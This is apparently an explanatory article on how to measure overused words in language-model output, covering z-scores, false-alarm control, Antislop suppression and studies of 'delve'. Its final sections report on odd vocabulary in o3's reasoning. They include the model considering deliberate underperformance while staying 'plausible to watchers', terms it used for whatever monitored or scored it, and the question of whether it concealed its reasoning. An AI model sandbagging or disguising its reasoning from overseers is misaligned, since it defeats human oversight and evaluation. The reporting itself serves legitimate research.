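For "goblin", adding 0.5 to each count gives 40.5 and 10.5, and the logarithm of their ratio is 1.35. The standard error is √(1/40.5 + 1/10.5) ≈ 0.346, so z is about 3.9. For "zephyr", the logarithm of 4.5/0.5 is larger, at 2.20, but the word occurs so rarely that the standard error is 1.49 and z is about 1.5. Ranking by ratio would put "zephyr" first, and ranking by raw difference would put "that" first. Ranking by z-score puts "goblin" first, and it is the word most likely to be a tic.

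Ranking words by z-score puts "that" a close second, even though no reader would notice 5% more of such a common word. Its z-score is high because ten thousand occurrences are enough to measure even a small change precisely. A search for tics should therefore also set a minimum frequency ratio, such as 2.

It also helps to use a prior in which α is proportional to how often each word normally occurs, as Monroe and colleagues recommend. The last column of the table adds a million words of imaginary general text to each model's output, assuming that "goblin" would occur 5 times in it, "that" 10,250 times and "zephyr" 0.5 times. This barely changes the score for "goblin" but cuts the score for "that" from 3.5 to 2.5. In the Senate speeches, a prior of this kind removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the Republicans' top 20 and brought in words such as "infant" and "brutal". Monroe and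 colleagues caution that such a prior still leaves a long ranked list, with no clear line between the words that matter and the rest.

### False alarms among 50,000 words

If two models use a word equally often, chance alone will produce a z of 3.9 or more, in one direction or the other, about once in 10,000 comparisons. That makes 3.9 strong evidence for a word that somebody chose in advance, as OpenAI's researcher chose "goblin". But a program that tests 50,000 words should expect about five false alarms at this threshold:

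50,000 × 0.000096 ≈ 4.8.

At a threshold of 3.5, about 23 words should pass by chance. Dividing the usual 5% significance level by the number of words, as in the calculation for OpenAI's first count, would raise the threshold to about 4.9, and "goblin" would fall below it.

That threshold is stricter than necessary if someone is going to read the list. Five false alarms matter little in a list of 500 words but would make up most of a list of eight. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore sets the cutoff so that the expected share of false alarms among the selected words stays below a chosen level. If that level is 5%, a threshold of 3.9 is acceptable when about a hundred words pass it.

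These calculations assume a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for words that occur only a few times. A developer can measure the false-alarm rate directly by randomly splitting one model's responses into two halves and comparing them. Any word that passes the threshold is a false alarm, since both halves come from the same model.

### Repeated words, longer responses and unmatched prompts

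The z-score also assumes that every word in a text is an independent draw, but words come in clusters. Suppose 31 of the tuned model's 40 uses of "goblin" come from one story about a goblin and the other nine come from nine different stories, while the reference model's ten uses come from ten stories. The word then appears in ten stories from each model, so the shift disappears when the program counts responses instead of words. Antislop's three-prompt rule would not catch this case, because the tuned model used the word under ten prompts.

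Milder repetition also inflates z-scores. If every word in both texts came in pairs, the true standard errors would be √2 times as large as the formula gives. A calculated z of 3.9 would then be only about 2.8 after correction, and the expected number of false alarms among 50,000 words would rise from five to about 290.

In lecture slides on a related model of political speeches, Benoit warns that standard errors calculated this way are probably too narrow. He recommends a block bootstrap, which resamples whole sentences. For verbal tics, the natural block is a whole response, since a story can repeat its hero's name in every paragraph. From a set of 2,000 responses, the program draws 2,000 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the word's frequency. It repeats this perhaps a thousand times, and the spread of the results gives a more realistic standard error.

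Both the total occurrences of a phrase and the number of outputs containing it are useful, even for a genuine tic. Paech and colleagues found 102 instances of "eyes never leaving" in Mistral Small 3.1's output for 96 prompts. From the total alone, we can't tell whether the phrase appeared about once in nearly every story or several times in a third of them.

However, the number of responses that contain a phrase depends on how long the responses are. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, then counted the phrase "rather than". For 200 papers from 2019, the phrase occurred in 60 of the human originals and only 20 of GPT-4o's versions. But the originals averaged 4,493 words and GPT-4o's versions 1,473, so the rates per thousand words were much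 closer, at 0.11 and 0.08.

GPT-6 Sol, a newer model, used the phrase in all 200 of its papers. These were about 30% longer than the originals, but length can't explain the result, because the model used the phrase 1.98 times per thousand words, 18 times the human rate.

The rate per thousand words has the opposite weakness for stock openings. It halves if answers double in length, even though readers see the opening just as often. A report on a model's overused words and phrases should therefore give both figures.

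Zamaraeva and colleagues also avoided unmatched prompts by starting from the same titles and abstracts. A model that writes fantasy stories will seem to overuse "goblin" if its output is compared with newspaper articles. Druck's analysis for Graphite, which found few em dashes in GPT-6 Astra's writing, similarly based its main n-gram comparison on 9,984 sets of human and model articles on matching topics.

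### Templates with open slots

Even a well-matched count of n-grams finds only fixed wording. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studies a template that denies one description to offer a grander one. Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for emphasis. Two of the paper's examples are "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation" and "We do not sell products. We build experiences." A reader recognises the same device in both, but they share no two-word sequence.

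Counting the fixed parts of the template doesn't help much, because they are common elsewhere. Suppose the template occurs 8 times in a million words from the reference model and 58 times in a million from the tuned model, and that each extra use contains "not a". If "not a" occurs 300 and 350 times in total, including its uses in other sentences, its z-score is only about 2.0. A program that recognised the whole template would get a z-score of 5.3 from the same text. Removing stop words makes the template even harder to detect, since standard lists include "not" and "but". Monroe and colleagues object to the practice for a similar reason, because it would have deleted "her" from a debate about abortion.

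The usual alternative is a regular expression, a search pattern that can contain gaps. Paech and colleagues use five of them for the "not X, but Y" family and find that some models use these constructions up to 6.3 times as often as human writers. One of the expressions lists more than thirty words that must not follow the gap, presumably added one at a time as somebody read the false matches. More importantly, whoever writes the search must already know about the template, so this method loses the main advantage of ranking a whole vocabulary, which is finding overuse without knowing what to look for.

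Search patterns can also be more accurate on model text than on human text. Boggia and a second annotator labelled 206 passages of Italian to test a simple search for the template. In passages written by models, 82% of the matches were genuine, compared with 17% in passages written by people, who mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. The model figure comes from just 26 passages, but a gap this large would make a raw count seriously understate how much more often models use the template.

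Zamaraeva and colleagues found the same problem in English. They compared papers on natural language processing from 2019 with papers from 2026, many of which were probably written with a model's help. The form "X, not Y" rose about fourfold, from 0.049 to 0.201 uses per thousand words. GPT-6 Sol checked 50 matches from each year and judged 38% of the 2019 matches and 94% of the 2026 matches to be genuine. Multiplying each year's rate by its share of genuine matches makes the rise tenfold. A smaller human check gave shares of 35% and 75%, which would make it nearly ninefold.

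Genre also matters. Boggia compared three sizes of Anthropic's Claude with human writing in seven genres. In speeches, the models used the template 33.5 times per 10,000 words, against 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, they used it 1.3 times, against 8.2 for people. An average over all genres could hide both differences. But the evidence is weak. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.05, and Boggia acknowledges that neither would survive a strict correction for seven tests. The human speeches also date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

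The precision of the search could also change these results. If the Italian precision figures held for the English text, the models' rate in speeches would be nearly eleven times the human rate, and their rate in informal answers would rise from a sixth of the human rate to three quarters of it. Boggia did not validate the English search separately, so the true size of either difference is unknown.

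A program can look for templates without a prepared list if it first labels the grammar of each sentence. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this to find out what makes some uses of "rather than" annoying. Two of the researchers judged whether each of 1,000 uses was annoying, without knowing where it came from. The team then tested whether each of about 640 grammatical patterns was more common among the annoying uses, with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Only a few patterns passed, and they differed between the two researchers. One disliked sentences that opened with "Rather than", while the other more often objected to contrasts between two adjectives.

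The two readers rarely objected to the same sentences. Of 652 uses from 2026 papers, one reader found 11.5% annoying and the other 8.3%, but only 13 of the 116 uses that annoyed either reader annoyed both. Both found a smaller share annoying in the 2019 papers, where one marked four of 248 uses and the other none. Readers can evidently agree that a habit has become worse while disagreeing about most individual cases. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* proposes measuring unwarranted incidence by having annotators judge each use, and this result suggests that the measurement will depend a good deal on who the annotators are. *Not X, but When* (2026), which examines the Mandarin version of the template, likewise separates the question of which expressions models overproduce from that of when their use is appropriate.

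### Suppressing a pattern and checking for replacements

Once Antislop has a list of patterns, it can suppress them while the model generates text. When a banned phrase appears, Antislop goes back to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. It divides the probability by 10^(10s), where s is a strength setting from 0 to 1.

When the ban is below full strength, the model can still use a banned word if the alternatives are much less likely. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving. At a strength of 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has a probability of only 0.0005, so the model still writes "tapestry".

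In their tests on Gemma 3 12B, this method removed every banned pattern without lowering the quality of the writing, as judged by GPT-5. But going back and redrawing reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

Paech and colleagues therefore also train the model to avoid the patterns. Each training example stops just before a banned phrase would begin and gives the unwanted token along with several acceptable alternatives. Training raises the alternatives' logits above the unwanted token's, while a penalty keeps the other tokens' logits close to their original values.

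With 2,000 banned patterns, this reduced their frequency in Gemma's output by 92%, and the writing score rose from 67.8 to 68.9 out of 100. With 8,000 patterns, it reduced their frequency by 83%. Direct preference optimisation on the same examples reduced it by 82% and 81% respectively, but the writing score dropped to 63.0 and 54.6. Paech and colleagues call for human raters to repeat the quality measurements and recommend that a person review any list before using it in a product.

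These percentages count only the banned patterns, so a model that replaced every "tapestry" with "mosaic" would score 100%. The Antislop software can address this by ranking the words again after the first round of suppression and adding newly overused ones to the list. However, the published settings for the 2,000-pattern run set all the quotas for new bans after the first round to zero.

Some indirect evidence suggests that training did not replace the old overused words wholesale with new ones. The variety of Gemma's vocabulary after training stayed between 95% and 101% of its original level, depending on the length of the list. When Paech and colleagues grouped models and human writers by their fingerprints, a version of Gemma trained in this way was closer to the human writers than any other model. A small set of new overused words would probably have affected both measurements.

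Templates may be harder to remove for good. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol revise its papers on 2026 topics in response to a critical review, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per thousand words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. Tracking only "rather than" would have shown an improvement, although the two forms together became slightly more common. The review had not asked the model to avoid either form. The model rarely swapped one form for the other within a sentence, so most of the new contrasts appeared elsewhere in the text.

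The first ranking can also miss a habit that is spread across synonyms. Suppose a model uses each of ten interchangeable words for unsteady light 20 times per million words, against 12 in the reference. Each word has a z-score of about 1.4, too low to stand out. Together, the words occur 200 times per million against 120, and the z-score for the group is about 4.4. A program can find the shift only if a person or another program has grouped the words by meaning.

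### Human text or the base model as the baseline

A word that is more common in a tuned model's output than in human text may already have been overused before tuning. Suppose people use it 10 times per million words and the tuned model uses it 40 times. If the base model also uses it 10 times, tuning is the likely cause. If the base model uses it 38 times, most of the excess was there before tuning, perhaps because the training data included text written by older models. The tuned model's rate is 4 times the human rate in both cases, but it is 4 times the base model's rate in the first case and 1.05 times in the second.

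Boggia suspects that preference training is the main cause of the template he studied, but says he can't test this without comparing base and tuned models. He cites a study by Reinhart and colleagues, which found that tuned models differ more from human style than base models do. That supports his suspicion about style in general, but doesn't show whether preference training is the main cause of this particular template.

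Comparing with the base model has the opposite limitation. The word that people use 10 times and both models use about 40 times would have a ratio of only 1.05, so a search for shifts would miss it even though readers would still find it overused.

Human text also has to be old enough. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles and abstracts of papers from 2019 and 2026. On the 2019 topics, it used "rather than" 0.75 times per thousand words, compared with 0.07 in the original papers. On the 2026 topics, the rates were 1.03 for the model and 1.11 for the originals, so comparing the two would have hidden the model's habit. Studies of "delve" in scientific abstracts avoid this problem by using a baseline from before ChatGPT. But a baseline can also be too old, as with the novels in Antislop's n-gram baseline, which lack much of the vocabulary of a modern story.

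A base model may not follow a request for a story, so a fair comparison could give both models the opening paragraph of the same human story and compare either their continuations or their next-token probabilities.

Developers who have saved checkpoints can also compare successive stages of tuning. Zamaraeva and colleagues did this with Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. On the 2026 topics, the rate of "rather than" was 0.44 per thousand words after supervised fine-tuning, 0.22 after preference training and 0.21 after reinforcement learning. These rates don't suggest that the later stages added the phrase, even though the same researchers found that open reward models and the raters behind open preference data favour it. But the phrase occurred fewer than 30 times in the first drafts from each stage, too few to rule out a modest rise. The commercial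 models that use the phrase heavily may also have had different preference data, and only their developers have the checkpoints needed to test them in the same way.

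## Whether preference training made "delve" more frequent

OpenAI never released ChatGPT's base model or any intermediate checkpoint, so outsiders can't compare how often each one uses "delve", the best-known verbal tic of the early chatbots. Researchers instead traced a change in published scientific writing back to ChatGPT, then turned to a different model whose base version was public.

### Twenty-one words in scientific abstracts

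Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words whose frequency rose between 2020 and 2024. About 7,300 words became significantly more common. Many of the largest increases, such as that of "omicron", had obvious causes. Juzek and Ward read down the list, discarding the words whose increase they could explain, until they had kept 50.

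To find out which of the 50 words might have come from a language model, they had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write a new abstract from each summary. ChatGPT used 21 of the words significantly more often than the human authors had. These include "delves", which had risen the most in PubMed, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words, as well as "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing". Use of "mash" had also risen tenfold, probably because liver specialists adopted MASH as the new name of a disease in 2023, but it isn't among the 21.

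It is tempting to use these rates to work out how much of the literature came from a model. If all the new uses of "delves" were in text written by ChatGPT-3.5, which used the word 183.17 times per million, the share of such text would be

(14.38 − 0.21) / (183.17 − 0.21) ≈ 8%.

But the answer depends on the word and the model. Juzek and Ward also had GPT-4o-mini write abstracts from the same summaries, and it used "delves" much less and "underscores" much more. The same calculation then gives wildly different shares:

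| Word | Share if the model was ChatGPT-3.5 | Share if it was GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| "delves" | 8% | 62% |
| "underscores" | 73% | 4% |

### The excess-vocabulary estimate

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, avoided having to guess which model people used. They worked only with published abstracts, 15.1 million of them from 2010 to 2024. For each word they calculated p, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it, and compared the 2024 value with a forecast from 2021 and 2022:

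q₂₀₂₄ = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0).

For example, if a word appeared in 0.10% of abstracts in 2021 and 0.12% in 2022, the forecast adds two more years of the same growth and gives 0.16%. If the word was becoming rarer, the forecast stays at the 2022 level, which makes the estimated excess smaller than it would be if the forecast continued the decline.

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected (the ratio p/q), and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected (the gap p − q). In 2024, 454 words passed the threshold for excess use, compared with 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic. Kobak and colleagues sorted the words by hand into content words and style words, without seeing which year each came from. The pandemic words were almost all content words, such as "respiratory", while 379 of the 2024 words were style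 words.

They then counted the abstracts that contained at least one word from a set of these style words. The share was 13.6 percentage points above the forecast for a set of 291 rarer words, and 13.4 points above it for a set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "notably". They took the average, 13.5%, as a lower bound on the share of 2024 abstracts that were processed with a language model.

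A short derivation shows why it is a lower bound. Let f be the share of abstracts that went through a model, L the share of those that contain a marker word, and Q the share of ordinary abstracts that contain one anyway. The gap is then

f × (L − Q).

Since L − Q is less than 1, f must be larger than the gap. For example, if 50% of ordinary abstracts and 90% of model-processed ones contained a marker, a gap of 13.5 points would mean that about 34% of all abstracts had gone through a model.

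The bound assumes that people who wrote without a model had not picked up its vocabulary. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that words such as "delve" and "meticulous" are entering spontaneous speech. Kobak and colleagues can't separate such borrowing from direct use of a model, though they expect the effect of borrowing to be much smaller and slower.

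*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) applies the method to full papers and puts the figure at 89% by the end of 2025. Some of the increase is probably because full papers are longer.

### What the finished model can't show

A model can come to use "delve" more often than human writers at any stage of training, so these figures don't show why ChatGPT does. Juzek and Ward also list the model's architecture, its algorithms and its associations with the scientific genre as possible causes.

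Juzek and Ward's 2024 study indirectly tested some of these explanations. The 21 words were far rarer in arXiv abstracts, news and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so ChatGPT probably didn't copy their frequency from its training data. Another theory was that "delve" came from human evaluators in countries such as Nigeria, where the word was supposedly more common. The study found no sign that it was more common there in a corpus of national varieties of English, but most of the corpus's collections contain only about a million words. If "delve" normally appears twice per million words, a collection in which it was twice as common would contain only about four examples.

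They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones. They measured per-word entropy, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. The base version's entropy was slightly higher on ChatGPT's abstracts than on the human ones (1.633 against 1.616), while the chat version's was clearly lower (0.886 against 1.051). Tuning had therefore moved Llama toward ChatGPT's style. But the measure covers the whole text, so the 21 words may have contributed little to the difference, and the comparison doesn't separate preference training from supervised fine-tuning.

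### Evaluators who disliked "delve"

If preference training did favour these words, people should tend to choose texts that contain them. Juzek and Ward recruited 201 participants in India and showed them pairs of abstracts for the same paper. ChatGPT-3.5 had written both abstracts, one with at least three of the 21 words and the other with none. Excluding careless participants left 607 ratings of 30 pairs. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174).

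"Delve" seems to have been the reason. In half of the pairs, the word appeared in the first sentence of one abstract, and about 58% of choices were for the version without it (p = 0.023). In the other pairs, about 52% of choices were for the version with the overused words, which is consistent with chance (p = 0.651).

Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had heard about "delve" as a sign of AI writing. If so, their dislike of it is weak evidence about the preferences of the people whose feedback shaped the first ChatGPT, before the word became notorious. Forcing ChatGPT to include particular words also made some abstracts worse. For instance, "surpasses" doesn't fit in an abstract that makes no comparison. The study therefore couldn't establish whether evaluators had originally favoured these words.

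### Llama with and without preference training

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Meta released in a base version and a version tuned partly with direct preference optimisation. They took 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020, cut each in half, and asked both versions to continue from the first half. They then used GPT-4o to remove repeated sentences and stray comments from the continuations, which left about 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from the tuned one.

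A program then reduced each word to its dictionary form, labelled its part of speech and tested whether its frequency differed between the two sets. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, including 28 of 32 words that earlier studies had described as overused.

All but one of the 814 words were also significantly more common in the tuned output than in the real second halves of the abstracts. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both comparisons use the same tuned output, and a word that was unusually common there by chance could be significant in both.

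"Nuanced" increased the most, from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, or 8,342%. The base rate represents only one or two occurrences, so the exact percentage means little, but the word clearly became more common. "Underscore" is a more reliable example, rising from 4.3 to 124.9. "Radar" also ranked near the top, because several of the original abstracts were about radar and the tuned model kept to the subject while the base model did not. Someone still has to read the list and remove such words.

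### A preference of 52.4%

To test whether people prefer the other words, Juzek and Ward changed how they made the pairs. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and the tuned Llama wrote 500 new versions of each abstract, this time choosing its own words. The researchers kept 8,710 versions that had between 90 and 110 words and contained none of the 21 words from 2024. Excluding those words avoided a reaction to "delve", but it also means the experiment provides no direct evidence about "delve".

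Each version received a score, which adds up the following for all its words:

(rate in tuned model − rate in base model) / (rate in base model) × 100 / 1,000.

A word that the tuned model used 11 times as often as the base model adds one point to an abstract's score. For each abstract, the researchers paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one, then selected the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score, matching them for length. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

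The study recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire workers in the Global South to give preference feedback. Nearly half failed checks on attention, speed or completion. The remaining participants gave 4,039 ratings and chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant (p < 0.01), but their main test treats the ratings as independent even though they concern only 30 pairs of texts. A second analysis, which allows for differences between pairs and between participants, estimates the same share, 0.524, with a z of 33.2. That z compares the share with zero, but the relevant comparison is with 0.5. The standard error implied by that z is 0.524 / 33.2 ≈ 0.016, so the share is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split. This gives a p-value of about 0.13, which is too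 high to rule out chance.

The result for "nuanced" also doesn't fit the theory well. A single use adds 8.3 points, more than the average total for a high-scoring version. Yet participants chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. These percentages imply that roughly eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only afterwards and suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had. They may be right, but there is still no evidence that evaluators liked "nuanced", the word with the largest increase.

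Even if the 52.4% is accurate, it may be too small to explain the shifts in Llama's vocabulary. In the usual model of paired comparisons, the log-odds of choosing one text over another equal the difference in their rewards. Here the difference is log(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096. Direct preference optimisation has the same theoretical best solution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so if β is 0.1, training multiplies the preferred version's relative probability by

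exp(0.096 / 0.1) ≈ 2.6.

The rate of "underscore" rose 29-fold, which would require about a 58% preference for texts containing that one word, but the measured preference was for texts with a whole group of such words. Repeated rounds of preference training could produce a rise that large, since four rounds that each multiplied the word's probability by 2.6 would multiply it by about 47 in total. Slight preferences could therefore grow during training, as Juzek and Ward claim, but whether they do depends on settings that their experiment didn't measure.

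A clear preference still wouldn't prove that preference training was the cause. The tuned Llama had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and training for safety and tool use. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible source because none of the other changes is known to cause overuse. But "radar" probably became more common because the tuned model was better at following the request to continue an article, whether or not evaluators liked the word. The versions in each pair may also have differed in other ways that affected people's choices, such as sentence structure. Juzek and Ward had no access to Meta's training, so they couldn't check its reward signals for a bias toward particular words, as OpenAI could with its own signals and "goblin".

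### Evidence from the stages in between

Models with a public checkpoint after each training stage show that the same reasoning can go wrong. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". To see when this answer becomes common, he asked the checkpoint from each stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, about 200 times. The base model never gave the word. After supervised fine-tuning, the word made up 14% of answers, but direct preference optimisation reduced this to 7% and reinforcement learning to 2%.

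Preference training made the word rarer, but someone comparing only the base and final models would see a rise from 0% to 2% and could easily credit preference training with it. The base model may also have contributed to the habit. Parikh found that across 96 questions of this kind, when choosing among about six popular answers, the base model already ranked first the answer most popular among the 105 models in 68% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning did not raise that share. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' test of Tülu 3 8B, "rather than" also became rarer during preference training.

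By contrast, *Not X, but When* found that the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y" became more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five model families tested, and again after direct preference optimisation in both families with a checkpoint for that stage. In the preference data for those two families, the share of answers containing the template was 14.7% and 26.5% higher among preferred answers than among rejected ones. Three of five reward models also scored "not X, but Y" above "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of comparisons without a tie, even when the context didn't call for the contrast.

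This is better evidence that preference training plays a role than anyone has for "delve", because it includes both the intermediate checkpoints and the preferences in the data. Even so, *Not X, but When* calls the evidence observational and doesn't claim to identify which stage causes the rise.

A follow-up could repeat the 2025 comparison, with the same half-abstracts, on the checkpoints from *Tulu 3* (2024), which cover three sizes of Llama 3.1. This would show when in training "delve", "nuanced" and "underscore" become more common. But a rise during supervised fine-tuning wouldn't entirely rule out preference training as a cause, because the fine-tuning examples may include text from an older model that had already gone through it.

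*Not X, but When* proposes a stricter test, in which researchers would repeat preference training several times from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, changing only whether the preference pairs contain the expression. If "delve" became just as common when the pairs did not contain it, a preference for the word in the preference data could not be the cause.

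## Unusual words in OpenAI models' reasoning during training

OpenAI's researchers used checkpoints that outsiders lack to date the rise of a group of odd words in o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. The words, which include "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade", appear in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Users see only a summary of this text, so they had little chance to complain about the words the way they complained about the goblins.

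*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes an especially strange passage from o3: "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade." Elsewhere, o3 uses some of these words in sentences that almost make sense.

### A count against web text

Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), compared each word's frequency in the chain of thought with its frequency in a 2017 collection of general web text, and looked for extreme outliers. Their word counts are in an appendix to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), and OpenAI summarises the method in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026).

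According to 1a3orn, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning on science questions as in ordinary human text. If the word makes up one in a million words on the web, o3 used it about once every 120 words on those questions. On alignment puzzles, which test whether a model will deceive the people overseeing it, "marinade" was 6,943 times as common as in human text. "Overshadow" was roughly 60,000 times as common as on the web.

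That last figure depends on the assumed web rate, but a comparison between the two settings doesn't, because both ratios use that rate as the denominator. "Marinade" was 8,344 / 6,943 ≈ 1.2 times as common on the science questions as in the other setting.

Web text is a poor match for reasoning, as general word frequencies were for Antislop's stories. Useful words such as "hence" and "compute" will therefore probably rank high alongside the odd ones.

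### Earlier checkpoints as the reference

An earlier checkpoint from the same training run is a much closer match, because it also writes reasoning and can attempt the same tasks. With several checkpoints, researchers can plot a word's frequency over training and see when it began to rise sharply.

Schoen and colleagues found that the unusual terms became more common during the reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, before its safety training. Someone who had read the published transcripts later asked how o3 had learned the phrase "OpenAI autop grader", and suggested that the model might have picked it up during the anti-scheming training. One of the researchers reran the analysis for "autop" and found that its rate started near zero and rose significantly during capabilities training, as with the other terms.

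The count showed roughly when o3 began using "autop", but not what the term meant. The researcher thought it might refer to a specific grading program that o3 had learned about in pretraining, or might be shorthand for almost anything to do with a test setup. The researcher leaned toward shorthand because o3 used the term in so many ways. The near-zero rate at the start doesn't rule out a grading program, since a model can know a term long before it has any reason to write it.

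Nobody counted "autop" until a reader noticed it. The same was true of "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which o3 increasingly used for whatever might be monitoring or scoring it. OpenAI says these terms, unlike "disclaim" or "illusions", took extensive manual review to spot. They are ordinary words in plausible sentences, so looking for large frequency ratios or strange passages doesn't reveal them.

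OpenAI then examined individual uses of these words at each checkpoint to see whether they referred to something outside the scenario the model was given. The words were rare early in capabilities training. Later they were more frequent, and a larger share of uses referred to outside oversight.

Changes in a word's frequency and in its meaning both matter. Suppose "watchers" rises from 2 to 6 uses per 100,000 tokens, while the share of those uses that refer to oversight rises from 20% to 80%. The word has become three times as common, but its use for oversight has risen twelvefold, from 0.4 to 4.8 per 100,000 tokens. If the total had stayed at 2, a frequency count would have shown no change, even though the share of oversight uses had quadrupled.

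Reading only a few uses of a word can also mislead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that GPT-5 sometimes correctly identified that it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI suggests that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. Across five deception tests, the model OpenAI studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". METR's interpretation is natural for a single transcript, but less so given how the word is used across many.

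### Newer models and other scripts

The odd vocabulary continued to appear after o3. An excerpt from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 includes the line "Ear illusions". However, Schoen and colleagues did not find the vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI has released that model's weights, so outside researchers could have run experiments on the vocabulary if it had appeared there.

Apollo Research measured a different change in GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026. OpenAI's system card reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

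A program can make this count of non-Latin text without a list of suspect words, but it misses odd uses of Latin-script words such as "marinade", so the figure doesn't show whether o3's unusual vocabulary persisted. The count would also include Greek letters in formulas unless Apollo excluded them. Because the comparison is between releases, it doesn't show at which stage of training the increase occurred.

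According to Apollo, the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and were more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. One long loop can raise the average as much as many sensible substitutions, so it would help to know how many chains of thought contain the script at least once. The same problem arises with words repeated within a story.

### What the odd words might mean

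1a3orn lists six possible causes for strange language in reasoning, several of which could operate together. Each predicts something that researchers could check:

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A new language that works better than English | Removing the words hurts performance a great deal |
| Accidental by-products of training | Removing them makes little or no difference |
| Filler that breaks up a repetitive line of thought | The words come in large blocks, and removing them hurts somewhat |
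| Deliberate concealment | The words are more common when people are likely to check the reasoning |
| Random drift | Penalising strange language costs nothing |
| Learned habits that conflict | The words appear on unusual questions, with no large increase over training |

Word counts test the concealment explanation most directly. 1a3orn points out that if the model used unusual words to hide its reasoning, "marinade" should have been more common in the alignment puzzles than on the science questions, but it was slightly less common. This is reasonable evidence against concealment as the main cause, though the puzzles and questions also differed in subject and difficulty. A model that disguised its reasoning everywhere would also show no difference.

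According to the by-product theory, the odd words spread the same way as a stock phrase that happens to appear in high-scoring responses. If o3 happened to repeat "illusions" before reaching a correct answer, training would reinforce the repetition along with the reasoning. Meta describes a similar pattern in its Code World Model report, quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's typology. Gibberish usually lowers the reward and declines at first, but it can increase later when some rollouts containing it succeed.

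A long run of "disclaim disclaim" has no obvious purpose, but other uses are partly readable. In one transcript, o3 considers giving poor answers on purpose while remaining "plausible to watchers", where "watchers" clearly means people who might check. A phrase such as "disclaim illusions of" something can also make sense in context. These uses look more like jargon whose meaning has shifted.

"Marinade" is harder to classify. In the published transcripts of a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, 100 of its 114 occurrences were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Such a fixed phrase is unlikely to be random filler, but it has no obvious meaning.

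OpenAI later released a few of o3's chains of thought from after capabilities training but before safety training. The shifted terms were already present in them, but one of the researchers who had studied the terms reported that repetitions such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer. The researcher concluded that these repetitions seemed to be a direct result of safety training. That stage included supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning itself.

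Both sides of the argument could be partly right, since new jargon could have developed during capabilities training and meaningless loops could have multiplied afterwards. A curve for the total frequency of "disclaim" would combine the two effects, so counting immediate repetitions separately at each checkpoint would give a clearer picture. The public evidence for the safety-training explanation is thin because outsiders can read only a handful of the earlier transcripts. Some people who have read them find even these harder to follow than the reasoning of other companies' models.

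### Whether reinforcement learning makes drift inevitable

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to expect language to drift. They define drift as

average over prompts of KL(H‖π),

where H is the distribution of human language and π is the model's. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning can move any distance from human language without losing reward. Supervised fine-tuning limits the distance, because its examples come from a fixed distribution.

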